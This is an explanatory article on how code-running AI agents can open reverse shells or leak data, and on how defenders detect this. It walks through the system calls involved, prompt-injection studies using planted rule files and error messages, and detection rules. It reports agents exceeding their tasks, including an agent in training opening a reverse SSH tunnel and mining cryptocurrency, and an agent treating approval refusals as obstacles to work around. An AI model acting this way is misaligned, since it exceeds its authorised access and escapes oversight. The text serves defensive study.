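# Reverse shells and data exfiltration by AI agents that run code: detection and the limits of sandboxing

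## How reverse shells and data exfiltration work on a machine that runs an agent

A reverse shell is a command line on one computer that someone operates from another, over a network connection that the first computer opened. Data exfiltration is the unauthorised sending of data out of a system. Both techniques are much older than AI agents, but they matter to people who deploy code-running agents, which are language models in a loop with tools that execute the commands or programs they write. Much of this code runs without anyone having read it. It can open a connection to an outside machine and hand over a command line, or it can send out private files. An attacker may have steered the agent into doing this, but a model can also do it without being asked while working on a task.

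Reverse shells and data exfiltration both use short sequences of operations that the operating system permits ordinary programs to perform, so neither requires a flaw in the system. Harmless programs also perform these operations constantly. This is a large part of why both are hard to defend against.

### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the local environment and the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.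 The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, written for developers who build on the coding agent Claude Code, describes the same cycle.

The most important tool here is the one that runs commands. In Codex, it takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, starts a new process to run the command, and returns the output. The tool can run roughly the same commands as the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the equivalent access in Claude Code as "any command you could run", which includes build tools, scripts, system utilities and package managers (programs that download and install other software).

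A model's request can be checked before it is executed. Claude Code has four permission modes, which differ in how they do this. In manual mode, the user must approve every file edit and shell command. A looser mode allows file edits and a few common file operations without approval but still asks about other commands. In planning mode, the agent explores and proposes changes without editing the source files. In auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so by default a program, rather than the user, reviews most commands before they run.

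Command output goes back into the prompt as text, so the contents of a web page, a project's documentation or an error message become part of what the model reads next. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Codex labels each message in its prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the message should have (system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order). However, whether the model follows this ranking depends on its training, and the operating system does not enforce it.

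### Processes, descriptors and sockets

When the harness runs a command, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and an owner. The process can do calculations in its own memory, but for nearly everything else, such as reading a file, reaching the network or starting another program, it must make a system call. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

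The kernel decides such requests largely by the identity attached to the process. Each Linux process carries user and group IDs, and according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, the kernel uses the effective IDs to determine the process's permissions on shared resources. It does not consider who wrote the code, so a command written by a model and run from a developer's account has by default the same permissions as one the developer typed.

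When a process opens a file or a network connection, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small whole number that marks a position in a table. The process uses that number for every later read or write. IBM's *Using file descriptors* explains that the kernel keeps one such table for each process and copies it when the process creates a child, so the child starts with the same access to whatever its parent had open.

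Three of the numbers have fixed meanings when a program starts. Descriptor 0 is standard input, where the program reads what somebody types; 1 is standard output, where it writes results; and 2 is standard error, where it writes error messages. Linux man-pages' *stdin(3)* explains that these typically lead to the user's terminal, but the parent process may connect them to files or other devices instead. The same program can print to a screen, a file or another program without any change to its code because it always writes its results to descriptor 1.

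An agent's harness relies on this convenience because it needs a command's output as text for the prompt. It commonly attaches descriptors 1 and 2 to pipes, which are one-way channels between processes, and reads the output from the other end.

A socket is an endpoint for network communication. A process refers to it by a descriptor number, as it does with an open file. Once the socket is connected to another machine, the process can read from it and write to it with the same system calls it uses for files.

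A shell is a program that runs commands, and the kernel treats it like any other program. It reads a line from descriptor 0 and starts the program the line names, whose output goes to descriptors 1 and 2. These descriptors don't have to be connected to a keyboard or screen.

### A reverse shell in three operations

Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, describe a reverse shell as a technique in which attackers open outbound connections from compromised machines to gain interactive access. The standard Linux version connects outward, attaches the connection to file descriptors 0, 1 and 2, and starts a shell. A command started by an agent's shell tool could perform all three steps.

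To connect, the process requests a socket. The kernel returns the lowest descriptor number that isn't open, according to Linux man-pages' *socket(2)*, which is 3 when 0, 1 and 2 are in use. A second system call connects the socket to an address on the outsider's machine, where a program is waiting for the connection. The usual type of socket carries bytes in both directions, so one connection is enough to receive commands and send back results. So far, the process has done only what a program does when it fetches a web page.

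The process attaches the connection with a system call that makes one descriptor number refer to whatever another number already refers to. If the number being reassigned is in use, the kernel closes it without reporting errors and reassigns it in a single atomic step, according to Linux man-pages' *dup(2)*. The process makes the call for descriptors 0, 1 and 2, so its input then comes from the outsider's machine, and its output and error messages go there. This call is also common, since shells use it whenever someone sends a command's output to a file.

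One more call starts the shell by replacing the program running in the process. The old program's code and data disappear from memory, but according to Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)*, file descriptors stay open by default and the process keeps the same owner. (A descriptor can carry a flag that closes it during this call, but duplicates made by the standard call for reassigning descriptor numbers start without that flag.) The shell therefore starts with its input and output already connected to the network.

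The table follows the descriptors through the sequence.

| | Before | After connecting | After attaching | After starting the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, standard input | Input set up by the harness | Input set up by the harness | Connection to the outsider | Connection to the outsider |
| 1, standard output | Pipe to the harness | Pipe to the harness | Connection to the outsider | Connection to the outsider |
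| 2, standard error | Pipe to the harness | Pipe to the harness | Connection to the outsider | Connection to the outsider |
| 3 | Unused | Connection to the outsider | Connection to the outsider | Connection to the outsider, or closed |
| Program in the process | The agent's command | The agent's command | The agent's command | A shell |
| Owner of the process | The agent's user | The agent's user | The agent's user | The agent's user |

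The outsider can now type commands and read the results as if sitting at the machine. Programs that the shell starts inherit its descriptors, so they print to the same connection.

In *Detect reverse shell with Falco and Sysdig Secure*, Huang (2020) demonstrates this end state by opening a reverse shell from a container (a packaged program with its own restricted view of the machine) whose only job was to sleep. The container then had an extra shell process, a single outgoing connection to an outside address, and descriptors 0, 1 and 2 all leading to that connection. These stand out in a container that should be doing nothing. Huang adds that a shell alone proves little, because engineers open shells in containers for maintenance, and that ordinary network traffic would make the suspicious connection hard to pick out. Both problems arise on an agent's machine, where shells and connections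 open all day. The change to the descriptors is more distinctive than a shell or a connection, and some detection rules look for it.

Huang also describes an alternative to the three-step form, in which a small program relays text between a shell and a connection. This method never reassigns descriptors, but the effect for the outsider is the same. Trizna and colleagues cite work showing that at least 30 legitimate Linux applications can be used to build a reverse shell, among them common scripting languages and network utilities. The number is less surprising given that any general-purpose programming language gives access to sockets and can start other programs. A machine on which an agent develops software will usually have several such languages installed.

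On a machine that runs an agent, the outsider's commands in a reverse shell also bypass the agent's loop, going directly from the connection to the shell without the harness handling them. The permission check applies only to requests from the model, so a user in manual mode who approves the command that opens the shell has in effect approved every command the outsider types afterwards. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the local disk, which is useful evidence after an incident, but for a reverse shell that file would hold the command that opened the session and, in all likelihood, nothing of what followed.

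Operating system restrictions, by contrast, normally apply to a process and everything it starts, so a shell started under them stays restricted no matter who is typing. The time limit on a tool call ends the shell session only if, when time runs out, the harness kills both the command and every process it created.

### Why the victim's machine makes the call

The word "reverse" refers to the direction of the connection. In ordinary remote administration, the administrator's computer opens a connection to the target machine, where a server program listens on a known port (a numbered entry point for network traffic). The administrator must prove their identity before the server starts a shell. The usual protocol is SSH (Secure Shell), which encrypts the session.

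An intruder can imitate the arrangement with a bind shell, a shell that waits for a connection on a port of the victim's machine. Huang counts an SSH login as a bind shell too, but security writers usually mean only the intruder's version. That version often has no identity check, so anyone who can reach the port can use it. Inside the machine, a bind shell differs from a reverse shell mainly in that the process accepts a connection instead of making one. The remaining operations and the resulting descriptors can be the same.

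The direction of the connection matters because of firewalls. A firewall filters network traffic, and a common configuration refuses incoming connections except to a few public services. Huang gives the example of a firewall that admits web traffic on ports 80 and 443 but blocks port 22, which SSH uses. An intruder can't connect to a bind shell on a blocked port. Rules for outgoing traffic are usually looser, because people and programs inside the network need to reach the internet. Once a machine inside opens a connection, the firewall lets the replies through, and a reverse shell receives the intruder's commands as those replies.

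Many machines could not accept incoming connections from the internet even without a firewall. Laptops on home networks and containers in data centres commonly have private addresses that can't be reached from the public internet, and the device that connects them to it translates addresses only for outgoing connections. Administrators therefore also use reverse connections legitimately, to manage machines that have no public address.

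The reverse SSH tunnel is the best-known of these. A machine on the inside opens an ordinary outgoing SSH connection to an outside server and has that server listen on an agreed port. Traffic arriving at that port travels back through the existing connection to a chosen port on the inside machine, or on another machine it can reach. The tunnel provides a route but not a shell, and the service at the inner end still applies its own identity check. A person who logs in through a tunnel therefore needs a valid login, whereas a reverse shell needs none, because the process at its inner end already runs as a user. The tunnel can carry any kind of traffic, including database connections, and may stay open for weeks. Engineers also set up tunnels for good reasons, so a defender who finds one has to establish who opened it and why, which can't be determined from the traffic.

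Outgoing connections are harder to block on a machine that runs an agent than on a web server that only answers requests. Agents download packages, fetch documentation and exchange code with hosting services, and the agent loop itself usually runs over the network. At every step, Codex sends a model service an HTTP request containing the prompt, including the output of earlier commands, and the response contains the model's next tool call. From the firewall's side, this closely resembles a reverse shell, because the machine opens an outgoing connection, receives commands over it, executes them and returns the output.

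Unlike a reverse shell, an agent harness has the user's authorisation and checks commands before running them. The user installed the harness and chose the service that sends it commands, which in Codex is a configurable address. Neither fact is visible in the traffic pattern. A rule that bars all outside parties from sending commands to the machine would therefore stop the agent from working, so a usable rule has to name the parties that may send them.

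### Exfiltration without a shell

Data can leave a machine without anyone taking control of the machine. A process can read a file, open a connection, send the contents and close the connection without a shell, reassigned descriptors or a session. A single web request is enough for a small amount of data. Even a request to fetch a page can carry the data out, because the sender can put it in the URL.

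A code-running agent can also exfiltrate data without writing a program. It can use any tool that delivers text to somebody else, such as one that posts comments, sends messages or publishes code to a shared repository. Such an act is exfiltration only if it is unauthorised, so the same operation with the same tool can be a leak in one case and what the user asked for in another.

The two threats also differ in how much time they give a defender. A reverse shell is useful to an outsider only while it lasts, so someone who responds to an alarm after five minutes can still cut the session short, perhaps before the outsider has found anything of value. Exfiltration by a single request is over in a fraction of a second and cannot be undone, so a defender who detects it without preventing it mostly learns that the data has gone. Anthropic makes a related point about Claude Code's checkpoints,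 the snapshots that let a user reverse an agent's changes, which restore files on the local machine but cannot cover actions that affect remote systems.

How much prevention can achieve depends heavily on the size of the data. An access key is a string that a program presents to prove that it may use a service, and many are shorter than 100 characters. A key of 256 random bits written as 64 characters occupies 64 bytes, and a 10-gigabyte customer database is about 156 million times as large. Over a connection that carries 10 megabits a second, the database takes about two and a quarter hours to send, and the key takes about 50 microseconds.

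An alarm that goes off when a machine sends more than one megabyte to an unfamiliar address would catch the database transfer within the first second, and a limit on the rate of outgoing traffic would prolong the transfer until somebody noticed. Neither measure protects the key, which takes up less than a fifteen-thousandth of a megabyte. At one bit per second, the key gets out in eight and a half minutes, while the database would take some 2,500 years. Limiting an agent's machine to a very low rate of outgoing traffic therefore protects bulk data well but does little for keys. Protecting a key requires closing the channel completely.

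Unlike leaked data, a stolen key can be made useless if its owner discovers the theft and revokes the key before the thief uses it. But a key often gives access to a much larger set of data. If it opens a database that accepts connections from the internet, the thief can copy the data from another computer, and the bulk transfer never crosses the network that the defender is watching.

### What the outsider gains

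A reverse shell runs as the agent's user, so at first the outsider can read, change and execute whatever that user can. If a developer started the agent from a personal account, this may include years of files unrelated to the task. If the agent has its own account with access to one folder, the outsider can reach only that folder and whatever else the system leaves open to every user. To get more permissions, the outsider would need to exploit another weakness or find a password that somebody left where the shell can read it.

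Code that an agent runs can often read credentials. When one program starts another on Linux, it passes a set of named text values called the environment, and developers commonly keep access keys there so that their tools can find them. Other credentials are stored in configuration files in the user's home directory. The agent's saved transcripts can also contain credentials, since they include the results of earlier commands and any secrets those commands printed.

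The outsider also gains a position inside the network. Commands typed into the shell run on the inside machine, so the connections they open come from an inside address. Databases, administration pages and test servers that refuse connections from the public internet may accept them. Huang describes intruders using a reverse shell to survey the surroundings, move to neighbouring machines and try to raise their privileges before stealing data. On an agent's machine, they could also edit the instruction files that the agent loads at the start of every session, and so influence its work after the connection has closed.

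By itself, exfiltration gives the outsider only a copy of what the code sent. Unlike a reverse shell, it doesn't let them explore the machine or connect to other systems from an address inside the network. A stolen credential's usefulness depends on where the service accepts it. A key to a public cloud service may work from anywhere, but a password for a database that accepts connections only from the company's network is of little use unless the thief also finds a way into that network.

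The contrast between reverse shells and data exfiltration is sharper for conventional malware than for agents. Interactive control is valuable to an intruder because a person can choose each command after seeing the result of the last, whereas a fixed program that steals data has to specify in advance which files to take. An agent already has that flexibility, because the model can read the output of a search, try another folder, and work out which of several files holds the current key. An outsider who succeeds with a prompt injection could in principle leave the searching to the agent and wait for one request that contains the result, without ever opening a reverse shell. For these systems, exfiltration is therefore probably a more serious threat than interactive control.

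### Four places to intervene

Much of the argument about defences concerns the sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and networks that code inside it can reach. Products differ in what they run inside the sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, run outside it and have to provide their own guardrails. An agent described as sandboxed can therefore have tools that run outside the sandbox, and an exfiltration attempt needs only one of them.

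Network restrictions apply to egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or sandbox. The strict way to control egress is with an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations. Allowlists can also cover commands. For example, Claude Code lets users name trusted commands that it may run without asking.

Defenders disagree about where to concentrate their effort. Some favour inspecting code before it runs, while the harness can still refuse to execute it. Others favour monitoring the process, because code can take endless forms but opening a connection or starting a shell relies on only a few system calls. A third group would block all outbound traffic except to an allowlist, to keep reverse shells from connecting and stolen files from leaving. A fourth assumes that harmful code will eventually run, and puts the agent on a separate, disposable computer that holds no secrets worth stealing.

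## How an agent comes to run such code

A code-running agent can end up opening a reverse shell or sending out private data in three ways. First, an outsider may plant instructions in material the agent reads, so that the model writes the harmful command itself. Second, an outsider may plant hostile code in a repository (the stored files of a software project) or a dependency (a package the project needs), which the agent then runs during ordinary work. Third, the model may choose the action while pursuing a goal, with no outsider steering it.

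These origins differ in who chooses the machine at the other end of the connection and in what the user and the model see.

| | Planted instructions | Hostile code | The agent's own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the destination | The attacker, in the text | The attacker, in the code | The model |
| Who writes the harmful command | The model | The attacker | The model |
| What the user sees | A command nobody requested, if the harness displays it | An ordinary command, such as one that runs the tests | A command nobody requested, if anyone is watching |
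| Whether the model sees the harmful part | Yes | Only if it opens the file | Yes |

These origins can combine. For example, a planted instruction may tell the agent to install a malicious package, and the hostile code may not be on the machine until a program fetches it at run time.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Coding agents read rule files, in which developers describe a project's conventions. Many developers copy these files from public collections. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned such files to attack Cursor 1.2.2, a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102.

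The AIShellJack test framework contains 314 payloads, each a planted instruction meant to trigger a particular harmful action. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. In each test, a script opened one of five software projects containing a poisoned rule file and asked the agent to refactor the code, that is, to restructure it without changing what it does. Both editors had approvals switched off, so the agent could execute any command without asking. A user watching the screen would have seen the agent refactor the code and run an unrequested command among the others.

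A program judged success by comparing the commands the agent ran with the one the payload called for. Liu and colleagues set a loose standard so that they could include attacks that started but then ran out of time or hit a missing file. An attack counted as a success if the agent's commands matched a fifth of the expected command's parts, or even one part that wasn't routine set-up. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The program had identified successes correctly in 99.1% of them, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole harmful action.

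Success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor on the most vulnerable of the five projects. The rate depended partly on the program around the model. On one project, Claude 4 Sonnet ran the harmful command in 69.1% of tests inside Cursor and 52.2% inside Copilot.

Exfiltration had the lowest success rate of the eleven attack categories, at 55.6% (25 of 45 attempts). Nine payloads were tried on each of five projects in Cursor, and between two and seven of them worked on each project. An attempt counted as a success if the command ran, whether or not any data was received, so the rate is a poor guide to how many secrets would have reached an attacker. The category closest to a reverse shell is command and control, which covers communication between an intruder and a compromised machine, and its success rate was 80%.

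These results describe mid-2025 products and models with every approval switched off, and are best treated as historical. Two studies from 2026 tested newer agents and applied a stricter standard, counting exfiltration only when the data reached a server the researchers controlled.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the instructions from a file to a live service. In its scenario, different developers are responsible for the two halves of a small to-do-list application, and an attacker controls the server half. To repair a failing test, the victim's agent has to call that server. The server replies with an error message that contains instructions, and the agent may follow them as if they were advice on fixing the fault. The attacker has no access to the victim's files, tools or prompt, and works only through the server's replies.

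The researchers tried ten attacks, 15 times each, on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both products were in their default configuration, which the researchers say let the agents run shell commands and contact local test services without a person's approval. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

Two of the ten attacks stole credentials. A fake access key reached the attacker's test server in 86.7% of trials on Codex and 53.3% on Claude Code, and a fake SSH private key reached it in 93.3% and 60.0%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the difference between the products is uncertain. The server was local, so the trials did not test whether restricting internet traffic would have stopped the theft.

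Fu and colleagues also tested whether it matters where an agent reads the instructions. They ran three of the ten attacks in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, putting identical text in three places and making sure the model read it each time.

| Where the agent met the text | Success with GPT-5.4-mini | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
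| A log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| A live error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The table shows that a low success rate for one kind of file is weak evidence about other routes into the prompt, so the top row doesn't establish that planted files have stopped working. The same text probably suits an error message better than a document. Rule files also differ from documentation because their purpose is to give the agent instructions, and vendors build their agents to follow them.

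A live service also lets the attacker react to what the agent does. In a further test, the service based each instruction on what the agent had already done, requesting first the machine's network address, then details of the internal network, and finally credentials. Agents running on three different models completed all three stages in all 15 of their trials. The researchers had fixed the sequence in advance, but a person could make the same choices. This gives an attacker much of what a reverse shell offers, because they can send instructions and receive results. But no shell is attached to the connection, so a detector that looks for reassigned file descriptors would not flag it.

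### Hostile code in the project

An agent can run hostile code without misreading anything, because installing a software project or running its tests automatically executes many of the project's files. The command visible to the user and the harness is the one the user asked for, and the address the hostile code connects to is somewhere in the project's code.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how often this leads to a leak. They took 20 real repositories in four programming languages and added code that sends a file from the machine to a server they controlled. In each run, they gave the agent Codex 0.130.0, using the model GPT-5.4, one of four tasks in a poisoned repository and let it act without approval. They varied the style of the request and the instruction files supplied with it, for a total of 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if the server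 received the secret. Separately, a language model judged from the transcript whether the agent had warned the user or refused.

| Task given to the agent | Runs in which data left | Runs in which the agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The rates for fixing bugs and adding features are low because the agent ran fewer of the project's tests and so often did not execute the hostile file. Caution does not explain them, since the agent almost never raised an alert during those tasks. The difference between installing and testing is harder to interpret, because the researchers put the hostile code in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the others. The type of file may therefore account for some of the difference. The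 researchers' explanation is that the agent treats configuration as something to check and tests as something to run.

The style of the request had a much smaller effect, with leaks in 20.5% to 26.5% of runs. Very short, vague requests had the lowest rate, but for an unhelpful reason. In one pair of runs that Zhu and colleagues traced, the vague request led the agent to run two test commands instead of six, and it stopped before reaching the hostile one. (Elsewhere they attribute the lower rate to more thorough exploration of the project, which doesn't fit this example.)

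Liu and colleagues also found that the user's wording hardly matters. In a smaller test, between 15 and 19 of 20 payloads worked with each of five user requests, including one for a different task. The agent read the poisoned rule file during every task, so changing the task gave no protection. Hostile code, by contrast, runs only if the task leads the agent to execute it. Phrasing requests carefully therefore does little to limit a developer's exposure to an unfamiliar repository; not asking the agent to run the repository's tests outside a sandbox does more.

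Counts worked out from the percentages for runs without extra instruction files give some indication of how much it helps if the model sees the code. When Codex was installing a project, reading the hostile file seems to have helped: data left in 37 of the 140 runs (26%) where it opened the file and in 11 of the 22 where it did not. When it was running tests, data left more often if it had opened the file (59 of 115 runs) than if it had not (12 of 44), probably because an agent that opens a test file is also more likely to run it. Across both tasks, 23 runs leaked data through a file that the model had never opened, so better judgement about the file's contents could not have prevented those leaks.

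Other agents leaked data less often under the same conditions. Codex did so in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 23.0% with GPT-5.5. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, leaked data in 7.7% of runs with GPT-5.4, so the harness again made a large difference to how often the same model leaked. Claude Code 2.1.12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%. That figure needs caution because the researchers' inventory records no completed task in any of the 610 Claude Code runs, and some of them may have failed before reaching the hostile code.

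Written security rules had little effect. When rules against running unverified code and making unconfirmed network requests were added to ordinary instruction files, the share of Codex runs with an alert rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. Leaks fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which is within the margin of error. Zhu and colleagues note that the alert often came too late to stop the code.

### The agent's own initiative

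An agent may also open an outside connection that no task or known attacker called for. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes such a case. The team was training ROME on Alibaba Cloud servers by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards behaviour that scores well. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes where it could use tools and run code.

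Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed machines on the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network control or an intruder, but the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the model's logs, it had started the tool calls that led to the traffic.

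In the instance that *Let It Flow* calls the most striking, the agent set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. Because the connection was outbound, rules against incoming traffic would not have stopped it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors assigned to training. According to the paper, the task prompts did not ask for either activity, and the tasks did not require them.

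The team explains these as "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools under reinforcement learning, meaning that the behaviour was a means to some other end. The published account lacks the detail needed to confirm this inference. It includes no raw logs and no information about whose address the tunnel led to, what passed through it or how it would have helped the agent score better.

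The address matters because a reverse SSH tunnel needs a server at the far end to accept it. The server might have belonged to a public relay service, which forwards traffic for anyone who connects, and the model could have learned of such a service from its training data. It might also have belonged to someone who stood to gain from the tunnel. The team built its training tasks from a very large number of public repositories, and ruling out the task prompts as a cause does not rule out an instruction in other material the agent read. There is fairly strong evidence that the agent's own tool calls produced the traffic, but weaker evidence that nobody had planted the idea.

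Even so, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, so the possibility can't be dismissed as a quirk of one training run. Whichever explanation is right in ROME's case, nobody was reviewing the agent's commands as it ran them, and the team learned of the tunnel because a control outside the agent's environment was recording network traffic.

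### What the origin changes for a defender

Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse harmful actions. Both measures act when the model decides whether to write a command, so they can help against planted instructions and against the model's own initiative, where the model can see the harmful action. After the incident, ROME's team built tasks with hidden security hazards, along with examples of safe behaviour for the model to learn from.

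An agent that refuses a malicious request may still carry it out when the request is reworded. Fu and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code almost completely resisted some attacks, including one that asked the agent to loosen a file's permissions. When the researchers reworded three of the resisted requests without changing the action, the success rate of the file-permission attack rose from zero to 46.7% on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code.

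Instructions that forbid certain operations can also block legitimate requests, because a rule about the operation alone can't separate a leak from a transfer that the user wanted. The same researchers measured this by pairing each attack with a similar legitimate request. When the model had a general warning that error messages might be unsafe, the attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that named the forbidden operations cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but Claude then completed only 60.7% of the legitimate requests, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%.

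Asking the user to approve commands has a similar gap. A user who reviews each command has a chance to notice one that sends a key to an unfamiliar address, whether the idea came from a planted instruction or from the model, but a request to run the project's tests doesn't show what code the tests contain. In a variant of their attack, Liu and colleagues used planted instructions to make the agent write the harmful operation into a program file instead of running it as a command. This produced a file with the harmful content in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran that program would execute the operation without being asked to approve it.

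A process that connects to an outside machine and starts a shell makes the same system calls whether a stranger's text, a poisoned test file or the model's own plan led to it. Controls on processes and network traffic can therefore cover all three origins, including runs where the hostile code was never in the model's context.

But an alarm from such a control doesn't identify the cause, which is why ROME's team began by looking for an intruder. The cause determines what to do next. If the agent followed a planted instruction, someone has to remove it from the file or service that delivered it, or the next agent to read it may do the same thing. If the project contained hostile code, every machine that ran it may have leaked data, including those where a person typed the command. If the model acted on its own initiative, there may be nothing to remove, and it could do the same in any environment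 that gives it the opportunity. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the agent's transcript and a record of network traffic, with timestamps to match the two.

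## The case for inspecting code before it runs

The main argument for inspecting code before it runs is that a command the harness blocks can do no harm. This argument is strongest for exfiltration, which can be over before anyone responds to an alarm. Rashidi (2026) points out in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that even a successful prompt injection gains the attacker nothing if the layer that executes commands blocks the action.

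Supporters also favour checking commands in the harness because it receives them as text before any process starts and has the user's request, which the kernel and a firewall lack. The check doesn't have to establish why the agent wrote a dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, blocking the action is the right defence whether the agent is following injected instructions, pursuing its own goals, or is well-meaning but oversteps the request or misjudges what the action will affect.

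A checkpoint can also return reasons when it refuses an action. When a closed network stops a program, the agent typically sees an error or a timeout, which it may treat as a fault to work around. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main agent in OpenAI's Codex tends to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle because its purpose is to complete the task. A separate reviewer makes the decision instead and returns its reasons with every refusal. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the refusals. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, adds that each refusal comes with an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

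A person can review the code, but people who see many approval prompts stop reading them closely, so most of the effort has gone into automating the review. The methods range from matching strings to using a second language model to evaluate the code.

### Three programs

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to detect reverse shells. The paper lists pairs of commands that look almost the same, although only one in each pair is harmful. One of the harmless commands tests whether a port responds, and another runs a program in a simulated terminal without using the network. Three short Python programs based on these pairs show what each method can and can't tell apart.

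The first program, a health check, opens a socket to a port on the same machine, tests whether a web service answers, and closes the socket. The second, a build script, starts a shell to run a compiler and collects the output. The third opens a socket to an outside address, attaches it to descriptors 0, 1 and 2, and starts a shell.

Connections and shells are too common on an agent's machine for either to be strong evidence of an attack. Only the third program gives a shell its input from a socket, which ordinary development work rarely requires. Suppose a team's agents run 10,000 programs in a week. 3,000 open a connection, 4,000 start a shell and 1,000 do both, but only two attach the shell to the connection, one for an attacker and one for an engineer's remote session. A rule that flags every connection would catch the attack but also raise 2,999 false alarms. Requiring a connection and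 a shell in the same program would still leave 999. A rule that recognises the attachment would raise only one, for the engineer's session.

### Matching text

A text rule takes the text of a command and returns a match or no match. It needs very little computing time, and anyone can check why it fired by finding the matching string in the command.

Splunk's *Linux Shell Pseudo Device Reverse Shell* is close to the simplest possible rule of its kind. It relies on a feature of some shells that treats certain file names as network connections, so a command that writes to one of these names sends data to another machine. The first clause requires the running program to be one of four common shells, and the second requires the command to contain one of the special names. The remaining lines collect context for an analyst, such as the user and the parent process, and apply a filter, initially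 empty, in which an organisation can exclude its own harmless cases.

Neither clause checks whether a shell is attached to the connection, so a health check written in shell that uses the same feature to test a port would match. Splunk lists network diagnostics as a known source of false positives, gives the rule a low risk score and ships it disabled. The rule would not match any of the three Python programs, because none uses the special names.

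Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod Exec Potential Reverse Shell* is much broader. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, can log each command run inside a container. The rule processes this log in six steps.

| Step | What the rule does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Keeps only records of commands run inside a container | Ignores other activity |
| Decode | Turns web-address codes back into ordinary characters | The log stores each command as part of a web address |
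| Extract | Cuts out the command and replaces separators with spaces | Lets a pattern match across several words |
| Match | Looks for any of 21 patterns | Flags the suspicious commands |
| Exempt | Drops commands that use the shell's network feature to reach one of eight common ports on the same machine | Spares local health checks |
| Keep | Retains the user, the source address and the decoded command | Gives the analyst something to investigate |

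Some of the 21 patterns describe a combination, such as a network tool called with an option that makes it start another program. Others describe a single behavior. A Python program matches if it imports the socket library and later calls the function that connects, so the Python health check matches. Elastic wrote its exemption for checks that use the shell's own network feature, so it doesn't cover this one. The rule also matches the reverse shell but not the build script, so it classifies two of the three programs correctly.

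Momeni and colleagues show a rule in which one of the conditions requires both a word for connecting or accepting connections and a word for starting another program. The health check has only the first and the build script only the second, while the reverse shell has both, so the rule classifies all three correctly. But if a developer pastes the health check at the end of the build script to confirm that the newly built service is running, the rule flags the combined file. It matches both words without checking whether the socket and the shell are related.

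An engineer could try to fix this by adding another required string. The same paper describes an engineer who compares a harmful command with a harmless one, finds a redirection symbol that only the harmful one contains, and makes the rule require it. This removes the false positive, but the rule now misses working reverse shells written without that symbol. Text rules tend to alternate between false positives and missed attacks, and somebody has to keep adjusting them as the organisation's software changes.

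The Splunk and Elastic rules also search logs, so as published they find commands that have already started. Splunk's default schedule runs a search every hour over the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, and Elastic's runs one every five minutes. A harness could instead check each proposed command against the same patterns and refuse to run any that match. However, patterns with a false-positive rate that is acceptable for alerts an analyst reviews may block too many legitimate commands.

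When the parts of a reverse shell run as separate processes, a rule can look for them starting in sequence. Elastic's *Reverse Shell Created via Named Pipe*, an older rule, fires when a machine creates a named pipe (a file through which processes pass data to each other), starts an interactive shell or an encrypted connection, and starts a network tool, all within five seconds. Elastic notes that the network tools are common on their own, but that feeding their output to a shell through such a pipe is unusual. This rule comes closer to detecting the combination, but it can fire only after the processes have started.

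### Following the program's structure

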